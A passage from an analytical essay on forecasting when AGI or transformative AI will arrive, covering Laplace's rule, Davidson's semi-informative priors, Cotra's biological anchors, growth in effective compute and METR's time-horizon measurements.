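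Allowing for unknown errors usually makes a forecast later, because an invention needs every requirement to be met, and an overlooked requirement can delay arrival but can't bring it forward. Suppose a model includes one requirement, which has a 60% chance of being met by 2036. If the modeller has overlooked a second, independent requirement with the same odds, the chance that both are met by then is only 36%.

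The history of the group's models fits this pattern. The model behind *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder. Eli Lifland distrusted the result and said 2030. When AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025, the date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Three corrections each moved it later. The new version properly allowed for software research getting harder as it advances, included the computing power that experiments need, and fixed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

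Lifland took this as a reason to add time to the new model's dates too, though less than before because the group had tested the new model better. The added time helped move his median to mid-2032, but by August 2026 his median was January 2030, earlier than the unadjusted model's date. If the August 2026 estimate is right, allowing for unknown errors moved his earlier estimate in the wrong direction.

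Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the same model differently, keeping his median where it was and widening his forecast on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. In August 2026 he became slightly more confident because three ways of extrapolating AI progress had produced similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo supplied guesses for all three. The group also accepts that existing views may have influenced the forecasters' choices, although they tried to make them before seeing the results.

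Forecasts of later arrival also tend to be less certain than forecasts of early arrival. AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence for a longer wait might make it more uncertain about the date. It expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly further into the future, so the same amount of remaining progress would take more years. Evidence for later arrival would then lengthen the late tail of the forecast more than it moved the median.

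Unknown shortcuts, by contrast, raise the chance of early arrival, especially when a forecast assumes a single slow route and others might exist. If the overlooked item in the earlier example is a second route to the same result, with its own independent 60% chance, the probability of arrival by 2036 rises from 60% to 84%. Halstead listed several reasons the model's forecast might be too slow. For instance, one AI system had matched human experts in preliminary tests at judging which research ideas were promising, and investment in computing looked likely to exceed what the model assumed.

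Lifland's adjustments delay the automated coder but speed up the progress that follows it. In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress. He still thought that unknown mistakes pointed toward slower progress, but he considered these known omissions more important. Because transformative AI may arrive some time after the automated coder, the two adjustments partly offset each other in a forecast of when it will arrive.

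If a model gives a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, correcting it could lower the forecast by at most two percentage points but raise it by far more. For a given amount of doubt about the model, the increase depends on the fallback, which is the probability the forecaster would use if the model were wrong. With 20% doubt and a fallback of 10%, the forecast rises from 2% to only 3.6%. Raising it to 10% with the same doubt would require a fallback of 42%, and doubt about the model does not justify a fallback that high.

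## What past failure alone suggests

A forecaster who distrusts every detailed model of AI progress still needs a probability. One approach is to ignore almost everything known about AI except that people have been trying to build AGI for about seventy years and have not yet succeeded.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to events that have never happened.

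Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI. Laplace's rule begins by making every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years fail if the last n did. The chance of success within m years is therefore

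P = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026, so the rule gives a 10/81, or about 12%, chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036.

This method gives more than 10% using almost no information, but the result depends heavily on when the count begins. It may therefore be weaker support for a sizeable early probability than it first appears.

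| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Failed years by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to represent thought as a system of symbols | 376 | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 2012 | Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 | 40% |

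The dates matter so much because Laplace's rule in effect predicts that a search will last about as long again as it already has. After n failed years, it gives even odds of success within the next n + 1 years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, compares this to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for one more month. Anyone making that guess would be ignoring what they know about buildings, most of which last far longer.

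The count should start late enough to exclude failures that are weak evidence about the chance of success now. Starting in 2012 is reasonable on those grounds, because the failures of the 1970s are weak evidence about large neural networks. But people choose 2012 because deep learning has worked so well since then, and the exercise was supposed to leave out evidence about AI progress. Applying the rule from 2012 would also have meant believing, at the end of that year, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly anyone believed that, and the 40% in the table comes from the same assumption.

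### A less optimistic first guess

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes its starting assumption. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first decade, which rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and people knew this before AI research began.

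He therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If this is 1/N, and failure lowers it at the rate he prefers, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance within the next m years is

P = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative" prior because choosing N requires some knowledge of how long inventions take, but not of how AI works.

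To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, his cautious estimate is 1/300, while an optimistic one is 1/50.
- **Other transformative technologies that scientists are now trying to build.** He supposes there are ten and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100.
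- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** If history contains two, the figure should be below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolved about one in 170 of the open ones each year. These are the best data of the four, but proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI.

Davidson considers all of these arguments weak. He favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. That value gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the first hundred years of research and a 50% chance only after 299 years. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly reports his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly the chance of AGI arriving between 2021 and 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would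 have given about 15% for those years.

With N = 300 and 70 failed years, the chance for the ten years to the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. It is 5.6% at N = 100 and 0.9% at N = 1000. The starting date now matters much less, since moving it from 1956 to 2012 only raises the central figure to 3.1%. Very early starting dates would lower the figure, but ancient years should count for much less than modern ones because technology advanced so slowly then. When Davidson weighted each year since 5000 BC by economic growth, all the years before 1956 together counted as about 220 modern years.

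Seventy years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far off. If the estimated chance of developing AGI in a given year started at 1/300 in 1956, those failures lower it only to 1/370. A skeptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 1% can't justify that by the failures alone, and needs a reason to have expected in 1956 that AGI would be extremely hard.

The failures count heavily against Laplace's starting point. Under his rule, the chance of seventy failures in a row was 1 in 71, while under a first-trial probability of 1/300 it was 81%. Someone who gave the two equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's rule less than 2%.

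A more optimistic first guess can even produce a lower forecast today. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. If they used a first-trial probability of 1/50 for the case where it was possible, then after the failures up to 2020 they would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7.9%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they would have put it at only 5.9%, because so many failures would be very surprising if AGI were that easy, and by 2020 they would have been 67% sure it was impossible.

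### Counting researchers and computing power

The estimates so far count every year equally, no matter how many people were working on AI. Davidson also tries counting research effort, and in one version a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as when each year is a trial. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so one year of it contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field.

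This raises the forecast for 2021–2036 from 4% to 8%. The same calculation for the ten years from the end of 2026 gives 5%, about twice the figure from calendar years.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. To set the chance per trial, Davidson estimates that one doubling of total research is worth about five doublings of computing power. His estimate is based on a seven-year period in which total research roughly doubled and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, or about five and a half doublings. The forecast for 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

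His central figure for computing power is higher still, at 15%, because he averages these results with others from models based on how much computation brains and evolution have used. Some of those models start counting only when training runs reached the amount of computation a brain performs in two weeks. That happened recently, so they exclude most of AI's history. If every model started in 1956, the central figure would be 12%, so the starting date matters again here after barely affecting the earlier results.

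The Open Philanthropy report gives these estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures up to 2020. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, lists 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The chance per year falls after 2036 because failures keep accumulating and because spending on AI can't grow at its recent pace forever.

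The 8% that people still quote covers sixteen years, six of which have passed. Davidson also calculated the probability assuming AGI had not arrived by 2025, because it was clear from the AI systems of 2020 that AGI was probably more than five years away. This gave 4.6% for the remaining eleven years. Counting only calendar years would give 2.9% for the same period. The difference comes mostly from the growth of research and computing, and partly from late starting dates.

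That 4.6% relies on guesses from 2021 about how fast spending would grow. Faster growth can raise or lower the estimate, because future growth adds trials that might succeed, while past growth that did not produce AGI counts as failed trials. The rapid increase in computing power since 2021 therefore supports early arrival only if the increase continues, or if the systems it produced are themselves a sign that AGI is near. By design, the method does not count those systems as evidence.

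Karnofsky uses these figures to decide where the burden of proof lies, not as his own forecast. He concludes that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because AI's history is short and investment is rising quickly. He puts the probability by 2060 at about 50%, almost four times Davidson's estimate, based mostly on other evidence.

### Does every year have the same chance?

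Nobody thinks AGI was as likely to appear in 1957 as in 2027. In the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of the explainer posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the assumption of a constant chance of success "obvious nonsense" and the conclusions worthless. Another replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments, any of which might have worked. The first reader answered that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light, and that dozens of designs preceded Edison's. On this view, an invention is impossible until its prerequisites exist and nearly inevitable soon afterwards.

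The history supports the critic, but it changes the forecast less than it might seem to. Davidson tested a model in which AGI requires two independent achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. With the chance of success in the first hundred years held fixed, the forecast for 2021–2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

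That result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. If three independent problems have all gone unsolved since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single problem. Problems in AI are not independent, since one technique has often helped with several, so 0.8% is too low. But knowing even a little about what remains to be done can change the forecast far more than refining how past failures are counted.

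The work's academic reviewers had related worries. Robin Hanson, an economist, notes in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that readers have to dig for a mathematical paper's key assumptions when they are scattered through the text. Another reviewer found the central estimate as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet money on it. This reviewer thought that a longer search would keep turning up relevant factors, such as a government hostile to AI research, and that a single probability doesn't show how little anyone trusts it.

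### If ignorance means 10%, what else gets 10%?

Few people who defend a 10% chance of AGI within a decade have worked through any of this. More often they say that nobody has a clue, so 10% seems about right. In late 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann objected that the same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the complete breakdown of the global financial system. If twenty independent events of this kind each had a 10% chance, there would be an 88% chance of at least one in any decade. Such events have been much rarer than that, so someone who really knows nothing should give each far less than 10%.

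Davidson's method avoids this problem because its inputs differ from case to case. People searched for the philosopher's stone for centuries, but no serious scientific field is looking for it now, and it may well be impossible. AGI has a large field working toward it, with rapidly growing resources, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist. Those are good reasons to give AGI a higher probability than the philosopher's stone, but they draw on knowledge about AGI beyond its record of failure. Even then, with calendar years alone, they bring the forecast to only about 3%.

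Baumann also denied that we are so ignorant. He argued that nobody can predict which hashtags will be popular in twenty years, but AGI would result from a broad trend, and people can observe how fast AI is improving and how technologies usually develop. He would have expected ground-breaking results all the time if AGI were ten years away, and he saw none comparable to the Go program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Technologies that attract heavy investment also tend to improve steadily, without sudden leaps. He thought more money would not speed up progress much if talented researchers were the bottleneck, and that interest in AI might even be about to decline. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

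Some of those who replied thought that we are that ignorant about AGI. One pointed out that small changes in the wording of a survey question could move AI researchers' forecasts by 75 years, whereas there is plenty of data on wars and financial crises. The same person would also give advanced nanotechnology 10%. Another questioned whether anyone can tell how fast AI is progressing. Evolution needed roughly ten times more computation for each step from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. Yet the difference between an insect and a lizard, two steps apart, seems much smaller to people than the one step from other primates to humans. AI could therefore be moving quickly through stages that don't impress anyone.

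Later events supported the second reply more than Baumann's evidence. Interest in AI did not decline, and systems that handle many kinds of task soon followed. But his point about ignorance does not depend on that evidence, and none of the replies showed why not knowing the date should imply a probability of 10% rather than 3%.

Another commenter noted that the 10% Baumann was criticizing came from a forecast for twenty years, not ten, and suggested that his 1–2% might become 5–10% over twenty years. A constant yearly chance would give only 2–4%, so the higher estimate requires a considerably greater chance in the second decade than in the first. That is plausible if research and computing keep growing, but the argument for it has to rest on that growth.

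Baumann's ten-year forecast runs to late 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 begins. If that happens, Baumann will have been wrong by the definition of AGI he used for the argument, which was the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. His forecast could still hold under the definition he preferred, which requires autonomous machines to contribute at least half of the world economy.

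## Uncertain requirements and fast-growing computing power

Counting past failures doesn't account for how close AI developers may already be to transformative AI. Another way to forecast it is to assume that it requires a certain amount of computing power, then estimate when developers will have that much. Nobody knows the amount, even to within a factor of a million, but a simple model can still estimate the probability that the fast-growing supply will soon reach it, as Brockman suggested it might.

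### The crossing model

Forecasters measure the supply of computing power as effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. Because the amount needed for transformative AI is so uncertain, forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

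Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next K orders of magnitude above today's largest training runs. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year for y years, it covers g·y of the K orders, and the chance of reaching the requirement is

P = s · g · y / K

Here s is the chance that some amount of compute would be enough with roughly present methods. The formula holds until g·y reaches K.

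If K = 15 and, for now, s = 100%, growth of 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) covers 5.6 of the 15 orders in ten years, which gives a 37% chance. Growth of 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders) gives 69%. A few years ago forecasters expected roughly the lower rate, but actual growth has been roughly at the higher one. Neither rate can last forever, so the last column of the table is calculated with growth falling to twofold a year after 2030.

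| Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2036, steady growth | Chance by the end of 2036, growth slowing after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 15% | 37% | 27% |
| 10.7-fold | 27% | 69% | 39% |

If s is 60%, the four figures for 2036 run from 16% to 41%.

When computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate, developers get through each tenfold range of compute in about the same time. If the compute required for transformative AI is equally likely to fall in each of these ranges, developers are therefore about equally likely to reach it in each year. Aaronson's uncertainty about the exponent does not spread the probability evenly across years, because it concerned the number of years, and each tenfold range of years is ten times as long as the one before.

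Unlike under Laplace's rule, failed years also raise the hazard rate here. With growth of 10.7-fold and s = 100%, it rises from 7% in 2027 to 18% in 2036, because each failed year rules out part of the range where the requirement could lie. If a forecaster starts with s = 60%, nine failed years should lower s to 36%, so the hazard rate would rise only from 4% to 6.5%.

The result depends more on where the range begins than on how wide it is. With fast growth that slows after 2030, widening the range from 15 orders of magnitude to 25 lowers the chance from 39% to 24%. Keeping the upper end at 15 but ruling out the nearest five orders lowers it from 39% to 9%. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore leads to a high early probability only for people who cannot rule out that it is close.

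### Biological anchors

People have long used the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would require. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's operations per second and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and each predicted the late 2020s.

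The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, the report Yudkowsky attacks in his dialogue. Cotra looked at the computation needed to train a system rather than to run it. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative when running in many copies. She first estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetical operations) the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Her six estimates are known as biological anchors.

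The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts this at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's adjusted median was about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The highest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved. She estimated this at 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ operations a second for each, as if every animal were a nematode worm.

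Three of the anchors in between assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The amount of training it needs depends on its "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The horizon could be a second for playing a slot machine or ten years for founding a company. The remaining anchor assumes a long horizon but a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

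| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

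The medians come from Epoch AI and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the shortest horizon and 20% to the longest.)

Cotra then estimated what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. The chance by 2036 was about 15%, according to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

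The crossing model gives nearly the same answer with a much simpler calculation. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 20 orders of magnitude, that growth adds 2 percentage points of probability a year, which is about how fast her own estimate rises between 2030 and 2050. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would add 5 points a year across the same range. At that rate, a forecaster who knew no more than Cotra did about what transformative AI requires would still have good reason to put far more probability on the next decade.

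### How the forecast went wrong

Six years later, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. Cotra had been right that progress would come largely from scaling up computation, and nearly right about spending and prices. But effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic progress, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander puts the growth she and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold. Computing power in the largest training runs alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as they had expected from both sources together.

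Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the forecast error, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over six years, the expected rate would produce about a 5-fold gain, while the actual rate produces about a 700-fold gain.

Cotra had relied mostly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, but she assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, but could not do the same for the efficiency of a transformative model that did not exist. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Image recognition was an easy task. Cotra wrote that she had spent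 less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would want a faster rate.

Cotra's reason for caution still applies. Algorithms that reduce the computing power needed to train a language model may do less to reduce the amount needed for a transformative one, in which case 10.7-fold overstates how quickly developers are approaching the requirement. Even so, the growth in computing power that Epoch AI measured, which excludes improvements in algorithms, is faster than the total growth Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

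Critics of the report found some of this at the time. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. If prices stopped falling, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 dropped from 78% to 34%. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the main criticism was wrong, because prices have kept falling, but that the aside concerned the input that mattered most.

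The strange biological comparisons drew more ridicule than the growth-rate estimates but distorted the forecast less. Alexander notes that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the dates. In his earlier article, he had also changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and the rates for prices and algorithms all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so the small overall shift did not show how far a large error in one growth rate could move the median.

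Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the safety group Apollo Research, came closer in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, written two years after Cotra's report. He assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, lowered the computation needed to match a brain, and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. These changes moved the median to about 2036. But a 200% yearly gain means efficiency doubles every seven or eight months, so even his most aggressive version, with a doubling time of at least a year, was too slow. By the end of 2023 he had also erred in the other direction, by giving substantial probability to AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026. No such system appeared.

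In 2023 Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude, based on a judgement, with little measurement behind it, that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The growth rates are better established, so the rerun is stronger evidence for the mid-2030s than for 2030.

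### Single numbers for uncertain rates

Cotra spread the computing requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude but used a single best guess for each growth rate. Matthew Barnett objected in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that the final forecast was too narrow because it left out uncertainty about those guesses. Hobbhahn made the same criticism.

Suppose the probability distribution for the effective compute that transformative AI requires is a bell curve centred 12 orders of magnitude above today's level, with a standard deviation of 5. If effective compute is certain to grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of reaching the requirement within ten years is 8%. If growth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 orders a year, the average is still 0.5, but the chance rises to 12%. Fast growth would raise the chance from 8% to 21%, while slow growth would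 lower it only to 2%, because each extra order of magnitude adds more probability closer to the centre of the curve.

The effect of uncertainty about the growth rate depends on how probability is spread across the possible computing requirements. The crossing model treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so the gain from fast growth and the loss from slow growth cancel out, and only the average rate matters. Cotra's distribution had little probability at the low end and much more in the middle, so assuming a fixed growth rate understates the probability that transformative AI arrives early.

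Cotra could have corrected much of this without knowing the true rate. In the bell-curve example, a forecaster whose best guess is still growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, but who gives a one-in-five chance to a full order of magnitude a year, gets a probability of 13% instead of 8%. Half of that 13% comes from the fast case. In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 was about 8%, and 2030 is close to the median of several forecasters today.

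Barnett expected the correction to make the forecast later as well as wider. He thought computation was getting cheaper more slowly than Cotra assumed, and gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. A commenter replied that widening the distribution would also put more probability on early dates, and that AI developers might beat general price trends by using specialised chips. Hobbhahn had shared Barnett's doubts about hardware but later decided they were probably mistaken, because chips designed for AI and less precise arithmetic had made progress faster than the older measurements showed.

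### Why growth has to slow

Effective compute cannot keep growing 10.7-fold a year for long, because much of the growth comes from rising spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. After four more years of fourfold growth, Anthropic would be spending about $10 trillion a year, an eighth of world economic output in 2020.

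The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a company whose computing grew fourfold in that time must have taken a larger share of the total. It can't keep doing that indefinitely. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. Electricity also limits growth. In September, Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times as big would need several new power stations.

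None of these limits has stopped growth yet. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, because newer chips suit that work better. The cost of chip factories is a more distant limit. One of Barnett's commenters, who works in the industry, pointed out that this cost doubles about every four years while the world economy takes about 25, so a single leading factory would cost the world's entire output by about 2080. Money and electricity will run short long before then.

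If growth in computing power slows, probability is concentrated in the years before the slowdown. In the crossing model with growth of 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2030 and twofold a year afterwards, each of the first four years has a probability of about 7% and each of the next six only 2%, so the first four account for 70% of the decade's total. If they pass without transformative AI, computing power would take 36 years to cover the remaining range, and arrival would not become more likely than not until about 2048. Someone can therefore expect transformative AI either in the next few years or in several decades, without thinking the years in between especially likely.

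Cotra's anchors show the same effect. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, a 2020 large language model that took about 10²³ FLOP to train, the biggest training runs now amount to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. At that pace they would pass the median for the 12-day horizon in about 2032 and the median for the longest horizon in 2034. If growth drops to twofold a year after 2030, they would pass the 12-day median in about 2034 and the longest-horizon median in 2043. Passing a median doesn't mean that transformative AI arrives, since by this estimate the biggest runs passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 and no transformative AI followed.

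The slowdown may be milder if AI starts doing much of the research on algorithms, as in Davidson's 2023 model, since algorithms could then improve faster while spending levels off. It may also be worse than the example assumes, because researchers test new algorithms on the same scarce chips, so a shortage would probably slow progress on algorithms too.

### When the missing part is an idea

None of this matters if the obstacle is something nobody has thought of. Astral Codex Ten's earlier article imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will too, once they build ships as big as the moon. Ships really were getting bigger, and the scientist could have carefully extrapolated their size, but space travel needed rockets.

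Yudkowsky raised this kind of objection to the report, though he thought it made early arrival more likely. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find a better approach well before then. Alexander sees no such new approach as of 2026. The closest was the 2024 discovery that models do better when they compute for longer before answering, which he considers too small to count. So far, scaling up existing methods has worked better than Yudkowsky expected. But a contributor to *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* points out that training models on problems with checkable answers has produced more uneven and less general abilities than people hoped. Epoch AI recently gave six models, including the top two on its overall index of ability, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

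The main reply is that compute also helps people find ideas. According to Epoch AI's account of Cotra's report, researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades earlier, but those methods became competitive only when enough computing power was available. Until then, nobody could tell which of the ideas were good. Experiments have become far cheaper since. At the price Cotra gave for 2020, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, as much computation as a brain performs in childhood, cost about $10 million. If prices have fallen as she assumed, such a run now costs about $2 million, and Anthropic's yearly spending on compute would pay for 20,000 of them.

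Such experiments help only if researchers are trying the right kinds of idea. Building twenty thousand bigger ships would not have led the Victorians to the rocket. Some ideas, such as those about how a system learns over a long working life, may also take years to test however many chips are available. More experiments therefore raise the chance of finding a missing idea, but nobody can measure by how much.

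In the crossing model, doubts about ideas lower s. If computing power grows fast and then slows after 2030, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 stays under 10% only if s is below about 25%. Suppose a sceptic gives present methods a 25% chance of ever being enough, but also thinks that, if they aren't, researchers have a 30% chance of finding what is missing by 2036. Then s is 47.5% and the forecast is 19%. To stay under 10%, the sceptic would also have to doubt that researchers will find the missing idea in time, or have grounds for thinking that the requirement is still many orders of magnitude away.

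## Will current trends continue or level off?

A forecaster who has no idea how much computing power transformative AI requires can look at how quickly AI systems are improving. The simplest forecast is that they will keep improving at the same pace, and that forecast has done well so far. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that people have kept predicting since 2022 that AI progress was about to stall, and it never did. But no exponential trend lasts forever, so the forecast depends on whether this one ends before AI becomes transformative.

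### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents software tasks, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

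In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold). By mid-year, the best models had reached the top of METR's scale. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

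The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from 40 benchmarks, shows a similar change of pace. According to Wiblin, it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which compute for longer before answering) appeared. Other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration.

A few months of data can easily mislead. In spring 2026 Anthropic's own version of the index made six months' worth of progress in three months, then went back to its earlier pace. Wiblin concluded in July that Anthropic had probably just trained an unusually large model. But in November METR reported a pace twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, which suggests that the slowdown did not last.

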